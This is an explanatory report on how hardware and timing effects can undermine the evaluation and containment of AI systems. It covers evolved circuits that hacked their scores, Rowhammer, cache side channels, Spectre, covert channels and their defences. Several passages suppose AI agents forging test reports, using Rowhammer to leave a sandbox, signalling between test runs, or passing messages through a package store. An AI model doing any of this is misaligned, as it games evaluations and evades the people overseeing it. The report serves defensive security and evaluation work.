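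SplitBench can't grade a speed target, because the submission controls the environment the program runs in. Most of the converted DeepSWE tasks still rely on the old test runner's report to show that existing features work, since converting thousands of those tests would have taken too much work. A submission could forge that report, but it would still have to return the right values for the new feature.

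Even a legitimate pass on a secure grader shows only that the code satisfied the tests. METR (2026) paid maintainers of real projects to review AI-written patches from SWE-bench Verified, and found that the maintainers would not accept many of the patches that had passed the tests.

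## Physical effects beneath digital circuits: evolved hardware and Rowhammer

Separating the grader from the submission protects a score only if the underlying computer works as its makers describe it. They describe it in terms of bits, which are always 0 or 1, but a chip contains voltages and electric charges that can take any value within a range. Its designers decide which values count as 0 and which as 1, and memory makers don't all make the same choice. Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014), in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, examined a memory module in which some cells stored a 1 as a full charge and others as no charge.

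Designers follow rules that keep intermediate voltages from mattering. A logic gate is a strong amplifier made of a few transistors, so almost any input drives its output to one extreme or the other. This takes a few billionths of a second, so most digital chips have a clock, and the parts of the circuit use each other's outputs only at its ticks, when the voltages have settled. If the designers follow these rules, a programmer can treat the chip as pure logic.

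A search process that rewires a chip directly doesn't have to follow the rules of digital design. In Rowhammer, an ordinary program can disturb the charge in memory it has no permission to use, without any rewiring.

### A tone detector without a clock

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996), Adrian Thompson described a circuit that artificial evolution designed on a real chip instead of in a simulator. The chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), whose wiring can be changed by software. It had 4,096 cells in a square grid. Each cell performed a simple logical operation on signals from its neighbours, and settings in the chip's memory determined which operation and which neighbours. Thompson used one corner of 100 cells, whose settings took up 1,800 bits.

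The circuit had to distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000. It was supposed to output a steady 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock, because the circuit could count the ticks in each cycle, but Thompson provided no clock or other timing components. A signal passed through a cell in less than five billionths of a second, while one cycle of the slower tone lasted a thousandth of a second, at least 200,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible.

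The search began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. A computer loaded each string into the chip, played ten half-second bursts of the two tones in random order, and measured the average output voltage during each burst. The score was the difference between the averages for the two tones. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation, and the program produced the other 49 by recombining and mutating strings, favouring those with high scores. After about 4,100 generations, Thompson could no longer see mistakes in the output. The run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

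Thompson had to correct the score for a physical effect. The measuring equipment responded slightly differently to the two tones, so a circuit that just connected its input to its output earned a small score despite doing nothing useful. Evolution stalled on these circuits until Thompson scaled the two averages by constants that differed by less than 1 percent, which reduced the useless circuits' score to zero.

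Thompson then tried to work out which cells the final circuit used. Discarding everything with no wired path to the output removed about half of the circuit. Next, a program held the outputs of individual cells constant and kept each change that did no harm. This left 32 cells that the circuit needed, including some with no wired path to the output. One cell's output was connected to nothing, yet holding it constant badly damaged the circuit's performance. Thompson suggests that such cells influenced their neighbours through the shared power supply or through electromagnetic coupling, in which a changing current in one wire affects another wire nearby.

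The timing probably had a similar origin. According to *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002), it relied on a subtle analogue property of the chip that changed the circuit's internal delays with the input frequency. The paper suggests that this property was parasitic capacitance, the small amount of charge that wires and transistors store without being designed to.

These properties vary from place to place, so the circuit did not transfer well. When Thompson loaded it into a different region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 percent. It also performed worse on another chip of the same model. However, a different circuit from the final population scored within 0.1 percent of perfect in the new region, and only another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance. When Thompson moved this new population back to the original region, the circuit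 that had scored best before the move also lost some of its score.

The circuit also depended on temperature. It worked throughout the roughly ten-degree range over which the chip's temperature had varied during the experiment. When Thompson took the chip outside that range, heating it with a light bulb and cooling it by opening the laboratory windows on a chilly evening, the output was no longer steady for one of the tones.

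Thompson proposed testing every candidate circuit on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. This is the same idea as randomising the physics of a simulated world, and in both cases no set of tests can include every combination of conditions. Such testing also gives up some of the benefit of evolving the circuit. The evolved circuit was very small for what it did, which Thompson attributes to evolution's freedom to use properties that a human designer would have had to suppress.

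The circuit exploited a leak, but this was not reward hacking, because the circuit did tell the tones apart and Thompson had set up the experiment to let evolution use any of the chip's physical properties.

### The oscillator that was a radio

Layzell's later experiments at Sussex included a clearer case of a false score. Layzell built a board on which electronic switches could connect ten transistors in a very large number of ways. He wanted to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a signal repeating steadily 25,000 times per second. Engineers normally set the frequency with a capacitor, which takes a known time to charge and discharge. Layzell wanted to avoid using one because large capacitors are difficult to fit on a chip.

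To score a circuit, a computer sampled its output 20 times at intervals of a ten-thousandth of a second. The samples covered only 2 milliseconds of the signal, or about 50 cycles at the target frequency. One part of the score rewarded a strong signal, even if it was only noise, because a random network of transistors almost never oscillates and evolution would otherwise have had nothing to improve at the start. The other part rewarded a frequency close to the target and was lower if the frequency varied between samples.

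Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1 percent of the target. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope, an instrument that displays a changing voltage, showed that they were not oscillating stably. Their output was weak and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. According to Bird and Layzell, these circuits had apparently picked up and amplified radio signals from computers in the laboratory. Those signals were steady enough over 2 milliseconds to produce high scores.

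The board had no radio aerial, so the circuits used its printed metal tracks as one, connecting them to an open switch. A circuit diagram treats an open switch as a gap, but a real one has a very high resistance, in this case at least 100 million ohms, which let the circuit respond to extremely weak signals. In many of the circuits that failed to oscillate, the output voltage rose when someone brought a hand close to the board and stayed high until the person moved away or touched something earthed.

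These circuits failed as oscillators, so their scores fit the definition of reward hacking. Bird and Layzell nevertheless found them more interesting than a working oscillator. They argue that the radio was only the second device to construct a new sense for itself in something like the way animals do. The first was an electrochemical "ear" that Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958.

The circuits that did oscillate also depended on surprising things. Replacing their transistors with others of the same type changed the frequency by as much as 30 percent. Some stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, despite extensive filtering of the power supply. Reloading these circuits made them work again, whether or not the iron was on, but only if the computer set the switches in the original order. Bird and Layzell think the circuits needed some starting condition, such as a leftover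 charge, that only this order produced.

In earlier experiments, Layzell had evolved circuits that worked only while the oscilloscope was connected. The oscilloscope gave a tiny current a path to ground, and the circuits relied on that path. Layzell confirmed this in a simulation, where the circuit worked once a resistance replaced the oscilloscope.

Bird and Layzell argue that a simulated circuit could never have become a radio, because a simulation contains only the influences its programmer thought to include. When Layzell simulated the successful oscillators, including all the parasitic capacitance that should have been present, they did not oscillate. Simulators have their own leaks, but leaks through unmodelled physical effects can appear only when the score is measured on real hardware.

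### How reading memory can change it

Most programs can't rewire the machine they run on, but they can read its memory any number of times. The main memory of nearly all computers is DRAM, which stores each bit as charge in a microscopic capacitor. The charge slowly leaks, so the computer has to refresh every cell by reading it and restoring its charge. In DDR3, the standard type of memory when Kim and colleagues did their experiments, each cell needed a refresh at least once every 64 milliseconds.

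The cells lie in rows, with a wire running along each row. To read anything in a row, the chip raises the voltage on that wire, which empties the row's charge into a buffer. The chip then writes the charge back. Each time the voltage rises and falls, it slightly disturbs the neighbouring rows and makes some of their cells leak faster. If this happens often enough between two refreshes, a neighbouring cell can lose so much charge that the computer misreads its value. The row being accessed keeps its charge because every access also recharges it.

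Kim and colleagues found such errors in 110 of 129 memory modules from the three major manufacturers, including every module made in 2012 or 2013. In the most sensitive of the three modules they examined closely, it took about 139,000 accesses within one refresh period to cause an error, and the speeds they used allowed more than a million. In *Retrospective*, Mutlu (2023), who co-wrote the paper, describes it as the first scientific study of the effect.

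Memory makers had known since the first commercial DRAM chip, the Intel 1103, that cells can disturb one another. They tried to isolate the cells better and tested chips before selling them. But as cells became smaller, they held less charge and lay closer together, and faulty chips passed the tests.

Testing for cells that lose their charge unusually fast when left alone would have missed nearly all the cells vulnerable to Rowhammer. Kim and colleagues identified about a million of these fast-leaking cells in each of three modules, and hardly any of them also failed through Rowhammer. Even in the worst module, the two groups had only 700 cells in common. Unlike Thompson's circuit, the fault also depended little on temperature, since making the modules 20 degrees hotter or cooler changed the number of errors by less than 15 percent. More than 70 percent of the vulnerable cells failed in all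 ten rounds of testing, which makes the errors far more predictable than those caused by cosmic rays.

Programmers assume that reading memory changes nothing and that writing changes only the location written to. Rowhammer breaks both assumptions. The neighbouring row may belong to another program, so Rowhammer also breaks the separation between programs that operating systems and sandboxes depend on. Kim and colleagues wrote that an attacker might be able to use this to take control of a computer, but left that question to others.

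### What a flipped bit is worth

Govindavajhala and Appel (2003) had already shown, in *Using Memory Errors to Attack a Virtual Machine*, how much an attacker could do with a memory error. They studied Java, a programming language that many systems used to run programs from strangers. Every piece of data in Java has a type, such as a whole number or a reference to a certain kind of object. Before a program runs, a checker makes sure that it never treats one type as another. This protects the computer and lets trusted and untrusted programs share the same memory without interfering with each other.

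Researchers had proved that Java's type system was sound, with machine-checked proofs for parts of it. But the proofs hold only if the computer carries out its instructions faithfully. A reference is a number that gives a location in memory. If one of its bits flips after the check, it can point to an object of a different type, and the program can use the mismatch to get around the restrictions. As with the data-compression program verified in Lean, the proof was correct, but the failure was in a lower layer that the proof did not cover.

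Govindavajhala and Appel wrote a Java program designed so that almost any memory error would help it take over the Java system. A single flipped bit in the program's own data was enough about 70 percent of the time. In a second experiment, they flipped one random bit anywhere in the computer's memory, and the program took over IBM's version of Java in 998 of 3,032 trials, or about 33 percent.

An earlier study, which they cite, found that a random error in the code of ssh, a widely used program for logging in to other computers, would compromise its security only about 0.1 percent of the time. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the errors were in different places. But the main reason for the gap is that nobody had written ssh to exploit errors. An evaluator who runs code from an AI system is in the same position as the Java system, because the AI system chooses the program.

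Govindavajhala and Appel's 2003 attack depended on a memory error, and they estimated that a desktop computer might go several months without one. To avoid waiting, they opened a computer and heated its memory with a lamp. Successful attacks took about a minute. In about 15 attempts on IBM's Java, the success rate roughly matched their prediction of 71 percent, and the machine crashed first in the other cases. Few attackers have the physical access this method requires, but Rowhammer removed the need for it by producing errors using software alone.

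Seaborn and Dullien (2015) combined the two findings in a post for Project Zero, Google's security research group. They built two working attacks, both of which exploited the assumption that memory changes only when a program writes to it.

The first attack escaped from Native Client, a Google sandbox for running untrusted programs written in the processor's own instructions. Like Java, Native Client checked a program before running it and rejected anything unsafe. A bit that flipped after the check could turn a safe instruction into an unsafe one. The sandbox also let a program read its own code, so the program could check whether a useful flip had happened. Seaborn and Dullien's attack could use 13 percent of the possible flips in the instructions it targeted.

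Processors keep recently used data in a cache, so repeated reads normally never reach the main memory. The attack relied on a processor instruction that empties that data from the cache, and Google changed the checker to reject this instruction as well. Seaborn and Dullien warned that there might be other ways to get the same effect. Google's change blocked their attack but did not make the memory more reliable.

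The second attack let an ordinary Linux program access all of the computer's physical memory. Operating systems keep tables that record which memory each program may use, and those tables are also stored in memory, where bits can flip. This attack was harder to fix on existing machines because an operating system could not stop ordinary programs from using the instruction that Native Client now rejects.

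Seaborn and Dullien saw flipped bits on 15 of the 29 laptops they tested. They used whatever laptops were available, so we can't infer from this how common the fault was. The other 14 might also have shown errors in a longer or different test. None of the desktops they tried showed errors, possibly because they had error-correcting memory.

### Newer memory and graphics cards

Some of the newer laptops in that test showed no errors, and memory makers had begun to build in defences. LPDDR4, a standard for low-power memory published around that time, let the computer request a refresh for the neighbours of a heavily used row. It also let each chip report how many times a row could safely be opened before its neighbours needed refreshing.

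Rowhammer attacks continued despite these measures. In 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich and Google published Phoenix, an attack on DDR5, a much newer type of memory that also has built-in defences. It flipped bits in all 15 modules they tested. The modules all came from SK Hynix, so the result doesn't show that other manufacturers' DDR5 is equally vulnerable.

Graphics cards use another kind of memory, and nobody had shown that Rowhammer worked on it until *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025). The paper lists several obstacles: NVIDIA does not publish how the memory is laid out, each access takes longer than on an ordinary computer, and the card refreshes its memory more often. The researchers still flipped bits in every bank, or section, of memory they tested on an NVIDIA A6000, despite the memory's built-in defences.

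When several people take turns on one GPU, a Rowhammer bit flip can change another user's data. In a demonstration, Lin and colleagues damaged another user's neural network and reduced its accuracy from 80 percent to almost zero. The effect can be this large because, in the 32-bit floating-point format, flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns a weight of 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which can overwhelm everything else the network calculates.

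An evaluator could easily mistake a model damaged this way for a bad model, since its score suddenly falls to almost zero. A flipped bit could in principle also raise a score if it changed a stored result instead of a weight, but GPUHammer's demonstration only made the model worse.

NVIDIA advised worried owners to switch on error correction. Three more attacks on graphics memory, GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge, followed in 2026. In August 2026, a Toronto team that included all three GPUHammer researchers published GPUThor. According to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, it is the first Rowhammer attack to defeat error correction on NVIDIA's GPUs. It worked on four workstation cards, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. On each card, with error correction on, a GPU program with no special permissions gained full control of the host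 computer. NVIDIA issued a security notice four days before the paper came out.

The kernels that AI systems write for speed benchmarks are also ordinary GPU programs, so an evaluator who runs untrusted kernels on these four cards can't rely on error correction alone to protect the host. All four are from NVIDIA's Ampere generation, introduced in 2020, and the result doesn't by itself show that newer cards or data-centre GPUs have the same weakness.

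### Error correction, refresh and counting

Error correction stores extra bits alongside the data. A common scheme uses 72 bits to hold 64 bits of data, so it needs 12.5 percent more memory. It can correct one wrong bit in each group and detect two, but three or more may go unnoticed. Govindavajhala and Appel estimated that if memory made up a quarter of a computer's cost, the extra bits would add about 3 percent to the computer's price. They thought this was probably more than the manufacturer's profit, which may explain why most desktop computers didn't have error correction.

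The error-correction scheme was designed for rare, scattered errors, and Rowhammer can cause many at once. In the worst of the three modules that Kim and colleagues studied closely, about 9.7 million groups of 64 bits had one vulnerable bit, which error correction could have repaired. Another 182,000 had two, and 2,266 had three or four. An attacker may need only one group with three or four. Error correction still makes an attack harder, and it can warn of one if the computer records each correction and someone checks the records. Govindavajhala and Appel recommend treating a burst of corrected errors as an attack and stopping any untrusted programs.

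Refreshing memory more often leaves less time for the disturbance to build up. Kim and colleagues calculated that existing memory already spent between 1.4 and 4.5 percent of its time on refreshes. Their most sensitive module would have needed a refresh every 8.2 milliseconds instead of every 64, which would have raised the share to between 11 and 35 percent. A smaller increase in the refresh rate takes up less of the memory's time but may only slow an attacker down. On one laptop, Seaborn and Dullien could flip a bit in less than five minutes. After they installed an update to the laptop's built-in software, which they think raised the refresh rate, flipping a bit took almost 40 minutes.

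Refreshing only the rows in danger would be more efficient. The computer could count how often it opens each row and refresh the neighbours when the count gets too high. In 2014, Kim and colleagues considered a separate counter for each row too expensive, because a computer can have millions of rows. They found that using fewer counters required resource-intensive searches, while approximate counting triggered many unnecessary refreshes. However, a 2024 revision of the DDR5 industry standard added an option to count how often each row is opened.

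Kim and colleagues proposed a method called PARA that needs no counters. Each time the computer closes a row, it refreshes one of the two neighbours with a small probability *p*, choosing between them at random. Any particular neighbour therefore gets a refresh with probability *p*/2. If a bit flips only after *N* openings in a row without a refresh, the chance that a neighbour goes unrefreshed for that long is

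(1 − *p*/2)ᴺ

With *p* set to 0.001, the computer does one extra refresh for every thousand times it closes a row. The chance of an error under continuous attack is as follows:

| Openings needed to flip a bit | Chance of an error in 64 milliseconds | Chance of an error in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.7 percent |
| 100,000 | 1.9 × 10⁻²² | 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 200,000 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 1.8 × 10⁻³⁵ |

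The protection is excellent for the modules of 2014, but it depends heavily on *N*, so a value of *p* that is safe for one generation of memory may be unsafe for the next. If a future chip needed only 10,000 openings to flip a bit, the formula would give an error chance of about 0.7 percent in each 64-millisecond period, and an attacker could expect to succeed within about ten seconds. Raising *p* to 0.01 would restore the protection but require ten times as many extra refreshes.

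PARA and counting also require the computer to know which rows are next to each other. Manufacturers can number the rows in any order, and they replace faulty rows with spares elsewhere on the chip. Kim and colleagues asked manufacturers to disclose the real layout, because without it the computer can only refresh every row.

Software can sometimes detect a Rowhammer attack instead of preventing it. Processors can count how often a program accesses main memory, and Seaborn and Dullien found that aggressive attacks stood out in these counts even on a busy machine. They did not know how often harmless programs would be mistaken for attacks, or how the computer should respond when it detected one.

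### What trial and error can find

The evolutionary programs at Sussex contained no information about electromagnetic coupling or radio. They changed circuits at random and kept the changes that raised the score. Human specialists, by contrast, designed all of the Rowhammer attacks described here, and they knew which physical effect they wanted to exploit. These attacks show that the hardware can be exploited this way, but they are not evidence that an AI agent has used Rowhammer to raise a score or leave a sandbox.

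One reason to expect this difference is that Thompson's search relied on a score that rose a little with each small improvement. Earlier experiments failed when the score registered only whether the output was above or below the level that separates 0 from 1. Rowhammer gives a search very little to build on, since a program that comes halfway to flipping a bit scores the same as one that makes no progress. A random flip is also much more likely to do nothing or cause a crash than to help. An AI system that learns purely by trial and error is therefore unlikely to come across Rowhammer, although no experiment described here tested this.

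The argument is much weaker for a language model that writes programs and has read about computer security. It doesn't need a series of small rewards to lead it to Rowhammer, because the principle has been public since 2014. It would still need suitable hardware and the ability to make the attack work there. The GPUHammer researchers needed considerable effort to do this on a single model of graphics card.

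## Shared hardware as an information channel

Rowhammer lets one program corrupt another's data. Programs on the same machine can also learn about each other without accessing each other's data, because they share parts of the hardware and each one's work changes how fast the others run. An operating system can isolate their memory without preventing these differences in speed.

### Lampson's confinement problem

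*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who gives confidential data to a service, a program that someone else wrote. The program might secretly pass the data to the service's owner. Such a leak usually leaves no evidence, whereas a service that does its job badly gives wrong answers that reveal the problem. Lampson called the task of preventing these leaks the confinement problem.

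The service can leak data to its owner by saving it in a file the owner can read or by sending the owner a message. It can hide a few bits in the bill, because the owner receives a copy. It can also alternate between heavy calculation and heavy disk use, which another program running at the same time can detect as changes in its own speed. Lampson used the term "storage channels" for files and other memory, and "legitimate channel" for the bill. He called the computer's speed a "covert channel", meaning a route for passing messages through something not designed to carry them.

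Lampson thought an operating system could close covert channels by making the service use the machine in a pattern that the customer had set in advance, even if this slowed the service down. Because the slowdown might be large, Lampson suggested the alternative of accepting some disclosure and limiting its rate. Steven Lipner replied in 1975 and, according to lecture slides from Purdue University, concluded that closing covert channels seemed to bring a "direct and unreasonable performance penalty".

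Lampson's service sends information on purpose through a covert channel, whereas a side channel leaks information from an ordinary program through unintended physical or timing effects of its normal work. The same hardware can often serve as either kind of channel. Ge, Chothia and colleagues (2018) point out in *Time Protection* that a covert channel shows the worst-case leak, because a cooperating sender can pass on more than an unwitting one.

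### How a shared cache reveals activity

A program gets the same value from the processor's cache as from main memory, only faster. The cache has limited space, so new data push out old data. Suppose one program fills part of a shared cache, and a second program's data then displace some of the first program's data. The first program will take longer to read the displaced data next time. It can infer from the delay that the second program has been active, and from which reads were slow it can infer roughly which memory the second program used. If the second program's choice of memory depends on a secret, the delays can reveal information about that secret.

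Ge and colleagues reproduced an earlier attack of this kind on GnuPG, a widely used encryption program. GnuPG decrypted a file repeatedly on one processor core while a spying program ran on another, and the two cores shared a cache. The spying program could detect each time GnuPG squared a number. The gaps between squarings were long for every 1 in the secret key and short for every 0. GnuPG's answers were correct, and the spying program never read GnuPG's memory. The attack worked because GnuPG's developers had treated the decryption code's running time as private. When Ge and colleagues gave the two programs separate parts of the cache, the spying program could no longer detect any activity.

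Zhao, Morrison and colleagues (2024) showed in *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks Are Feasible in the Modern Public Cloud* that these attacks work on cloud servers, where many customers' programs disturb the cache. Some people had doubted this because most demonstrations took place on quiet laboratory machines.

### Discarded work that leaves traces

In January 2018, researchers disclosed two flaws, Spectre and Meltdown, that let programs extract data they had no permission to read. Both depend on processors running instructions before knowing whether they are needed. When a program reaches a decision, the processor often lacks the information to settle it, so it predicts the outcome and continues. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results and takes the other path. According to the processor's instruction set, the discarded steps never happened, but they may have loaded data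 into the cache, and the processor doesn't remove it. Schwarzl and Pedersen, in *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers*, compare this to a hiker who takes a wrong turn and walks back, leaving footprints in the mud.

In Spectre, a wrong prediction by the processor briefly takes a program past one of its own safety checks. For example, a program may check that a position lies within a list before reading it. If the processor wrongly predicts that the check will succeed, it may read a value beyond the end of the list before detecting the mistake. It then discards the value and any steps that used it, but those steps may already have loaded different data into the cache depending on the value, which a timing measurement can then reveal. In Meltdown, which mainly affected Intel processors, the processor blocked a program from reading the operating system's memory only after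 briefly using the forbidden value.

Operating system developers fixed Meltdown by removing nearly all of the kernel's memory from the memory map that ordinary programs use, and processor makers later fixed it in hardware. Spectre is harder to fix because processors get much of their speed from prediction. Programmers have added instructions that stop prediction at sensitive points, operating systems clear the processor's prediction history when they switch between programs, and browser makers have put different websites in separate processes.

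Spectre also made covert channels more worrying. Security specialists had considered them a lesser threat because they need a cooperating sender inside the protected program. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) explains that Spectre builds that sender out of pieces of benign code.

### What a noisy channel can carry

Timing measurements contain errors because many other things also affect a program's speed. These errors slow a channel down but don't close it. Lampson noted that a suitable code can send information reliably "no matter how small the effects" on the system are, as long as they are not zero.

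Information theory gives the limit. Suppose each use of a channel carries a 0 or a 1, and the receiver gets the wrong one with probability *p*. The capacity is the largest amount of information per use that any code can deliver reliably:

C = 1 − H(*p*), where H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

H(*p*) measures how uncertain the receiver is about whether a given bit is wrong. At an error rate of 10 percent, the two terms are about 0.332 and 0.137, so H is 0.469 and each use carries about 0.53 bits. If the receiver could tell which bits had failed, the capacity would be 0.9 bits per use. The rest of the loss comes from not knowing where the errors are.

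The capacity is zero only when *p* is exactly one half, where the receiver does no better than tossing a coin. A defender who adds less noise than that slows the leak but does not stop it. At an error rate of 40 percent, each use still carries about 0.03 bits, so a sender needs about 34 uses per bit instead of two.

Ge and colleagues built a covert channel with four signals between two programs that had separate parts of the cache but used the same operating system kernel. The sender either stayed idle or made one of three kinds of request to the kernel, and the receiver measured how the kernel's work affected the cache. This worked because the programs still shared the kernel's memory, even though their own memory was separate. Four signals could carry at most two bits per use, and this channel carried about 0.79 bits every two milliseconds, or 395 bits per second. Giving each program its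 own copy of the kernel reduced the channel to 0.0006 bits per use.

### Three results from 2026

Cloudflare Workers runs customers' programs on servers close to their users. To save time and memory, Cloudflare puts thousands of customers' programs in a single operating system process and relies on the JavaScript language to keep them apart. A Spectre attack can get around the language's rules, so Cloudflare added further defences. It froze the clock while a program was calculating, banned features that programs could use to build their own clocks, and looked for programs that behaved like a Spectre attack so it could move them to separate processes.

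*Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) showed that these defenses were not enough. The frozen clock relied on programs being unable to measure small differences in time without a good local clock. But programs on the service can communicate with other computers, which have clocks, and the researchers magnified the differences until a distant clock could register them. The detector isolated a suspicious program only after a run had finished, on the assumption that an attack would need many short runs, but a single run could last more than 20 hours.

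The researchers, some of whom work for Cloudflare, attacked only programs they had set up themselves. They extracted a login token from one program at up to 12 bits per second, with 99.16 percent accuracy. In 2021, Cloudflare had measured 120 bits per hour under ideal conditions, which is 360 times slower. Cloudflare has since added a processor-enforced boundary around each customer's memory, removed the kind of memory reference the attack used, and changed its detector to handle long runs. Schwarzl and Pedersen say that neither of the first two measures is a complete defence against Spectre. They found no sign that anyone had used the attack against customers in the previous three years.

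The second result, from Trujillo and Yan's *TONTOU*, is that an attacker can contaminate the prediction circuits again after they have been cleaned. There is always a gap between the cleaning and the next prediction, though on some AMD processors it is only two instructions long. Defenders had assumed that nothing an attacker controlled could interfere during the gap. But a computer can pause at almost any point for an interrupt, a short routine task such as responding to a timer, and ordinary programs can set timers. Trujillo and Yan found that a well-timed interrupt could contaminate the circuits, a technique they call Interrupt Injection.

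On AMD's Zen 2 processors, they used it to read the Linux kernel's memory at 5.47 bytes per second with about 92 percent accuracy. In five of ten attempts, they found the file that holds the administrator's password in scrambled form. The Hacker News (2026) reports that two AMD engineers wrote a Linux fix dated June 2. If an interrupt arrives in the gap, the kernel now acts as though the protective sequence had finished and avoids the risky instruction. AMD's *Safe RET Interrupt Vulnerability* attributes the problem to the way Linux implemented the defence.

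Trujillo and Yan also caused wrong predictions on Intel processors, but did not build a complete attack there. Intel's *TONTOU* (2026) says existing advice covers the behaviour, so it offers no further guidance. Trujillo and Yan reply that this advice doesn't mention interrupts and that Linux's default settings don't prevent the technique. Blocking interrupts during the gap would be a more general fix, but MIT News' *New type of attack can slip past the defenses* reports that it would probably slow computers down too much.

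Researchers found both of these flaws by studying particular defences. *TREVEX* (2026), from the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, describes a tool that searches for new flaws automatically. It tests a finished chip, without access to the chip's internal design, and reports any unexpected flow of data from one program's discarded work to another program. On 20 processor designs from Intel, AMD and Zhaoxin, the tool rediscovered known flaws and found a new one in AMD's floating-point divider, the circuit that divides numbers with fractional parts. Programs take turns using the divider, which is assumed to reveal nothing about the program that used it before. *TREVEX* shows that even a malicious website could use the flaw to extract data from the operating system. Other researchers have trained learning systems to search for flaws of this kind.

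AMD considers the practical risk limited, partly because the flaw exposes only certain kinds of data. *Xen Security Advisory 488 v1*, from the developers of software that runs several virtual machines on one computer, warns that an attacker might obtain other virtual machines' data. The developers published a patch with the warning. The 20 designs were a test of the tool, not a random sample of processors, so the results can't show what share of chips have undiscovered flaws.

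### A key in seconds, a model in millennia

The speed of a channel determines which secrets are at risk. The table compares the time needed to extract a 256-bit encryption key with the time needed to extract a terabyte of data, roughly the size of a large AI model's weights. These times don't account for errors or the attacker's preparation.

| Demonstration | Rate | 256-bit key | One terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
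| Cloudflare Workers, 2021 | 120 bits per hour | 2.1 hours | 7.6 million years |
| Cloudflare Workers, 2026 | 12 bits per second | 21 seconds | 21,000 years |
| Interrupt Injection on Zen 2, 2026 | about 44 bits per second | 6 seconds | 5,800 years |
| Covert channel through a shared kernel, 2018 | 395 bits per second | 0.6 seconds | 640 years |

Errors add little to the time needed to send a key. If 99.16 percent accuracy means that each bit has a 0.84 percent chance of being wrong, about two bits of a 256-bit key would be wrong on average. By the channel capacity formula, each bit received would then carry about 0.93 bits of information, so sending the key with an ideal error-correcting code would take 23 seconds instead of 21.

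A channel would have to carry about three million bits per second to copy a terabyte in a month. Lampson's less demanding option of limiting the channel's rate can therefore protect a model's weights very well, but it would do very little to protect a password or the two-bit answer to a four-option multiple-choice question.

### Tests that share a machine

*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) lists requirements for a container in which to test AI systems of roughly human ability or above. One is that experiments on the same hardware must have no way to exchange messages through what the paper calls "information side-channels". In the terms used here, these are covert channels, since both ends would be cooperating. Another is that an AI system should not be able to store information that survives from one test to the next.

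If an evaluator repeats a test and treats the results as independent, contact between the runs would undermine that assumption. Babcock and colleagues raised this concern in 2016 about future systems, and they did not measure any channel or describe an AI system using one.

They also do not discuss whether an AI system could learn a hidden answer through a side channel. The closest published case is the cloud scenario in Ge and colleagues' paper, where one virtual machine infers a secret held by another on the same processor. An AI agent's program would be in a similar position if it ran beside a grader that was using the answers. Grading after the agent has finished, as Terminal-Bench 3 does, would also help, because the grader doesn't need the answers while the agent is running.

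Timing channels matter most after an evaluator has closed the easier routes. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (Heiser, Klein and Murray, 2019) makes this point about cloud computing, where a malicious program that can use the network does not need a covert channel through the processor. The same is true of an agent with internet access. The package store that AI agents used as a message board in 2026 was a storage channel in Lampson's sense, so defences against timing channels would not have closed it.

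### Separate machines and coarser clocks

Running programs on separate machines removes the shared processor, cache and memory. Cloud companies can't do this for every customer because their business depends on sharing hardware, but an evaluator with a few sensitive tests may be able to afford it. Babcock and colleagues warn that even a computer with no network connection is harder to isolate than it sounds. Developers may connect it to something to get around a technical problem, and a program can affect the radio signals it gives off.

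Separate cores on one machine offer less protection, since they usually share a large cache. Many processors can also use hyperthreading to run two programs on a single core at the same time. Heiser and colleagues call this "fundamentally insecure" when the two programs don't trust each other, because the programs share almost everything in the core. An operator can switch hyperthreading off or let only one customer use a core at a time, but either choice uses the processor less fully.

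Making clocks coarser is easy, and browser makers did it after early attacks. *Fantastic Timers and Where to Find Them*, a 2017 paper that tested this defense, reports that programs in every major browser could get much finer measurements than the official clock allowed, and concludes that lowering the clock's resolution "does not mitigate any attack". The attack on Cloudflare Workers led to a similar conclusion nine years later.

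In principle, an operating system could give each program a virtual clock that depends only on the program's own activity. Lipner considered this in 1975 but saw that users also have a sense of time from outside the computer. Ge and colleagues think the approach is practical only in very restricted settings. They describe one system, StopWatch, that runs three copies of everything and reports each event at the median of the three times. It works, but it makes the system much slower.

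### Time protection

Ge and colleagues instead let programs keep their clocks and remove the timing differences those clocks could reveal. They call this time protection, by analogy with memory protection in operating systems. They built it into an experimental version of seL4, a very small operating system kernel with machine-checked proofs of its security.

Time protection divides hardware that programs use at the same time and resets hardware that they take turns using. The location of data in main memory determines which part of a large cache can hold it, so the kernel can divide the cache without special hardware by giving each program memory that maps to a different part. Each program also gets its own copy of the kernel, to close the channel that carried 395 bits per second.

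A core's small caches and prediction circuits can't be divided this way, so the kernel resets them whenever it switches between programs that must stay apart. The reset takes longer if the last program left a lot of unsaved data in the cache, and this delay is itself a channel. On an Arm processor, it carried about 1.4 bits per switch. The kernel therefore makes every switch take the same amount of time, long enough for the slowest reset.

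The slowdowns were much smaller than Lipner had feared. Resetting the small caches on an Intel processor took about 27 microseconds, or 0.3 percent of a typical 10-millisecond turn, while resetting all its caches would have taken about 5 percent. Dividing the cache slowed most of the test programs by less than 2 percent on the Intel processor and by less than 1 percent on the Arm one. A program that needs a lot of cache can slow down more. One slowed by 6.5 percent on the Arm processor with half the cache and by 2.5 percent with three quarters. Some programs ran faster with the divided cache when an attacking program was competing for space, because the attacker could no longer displace their data.

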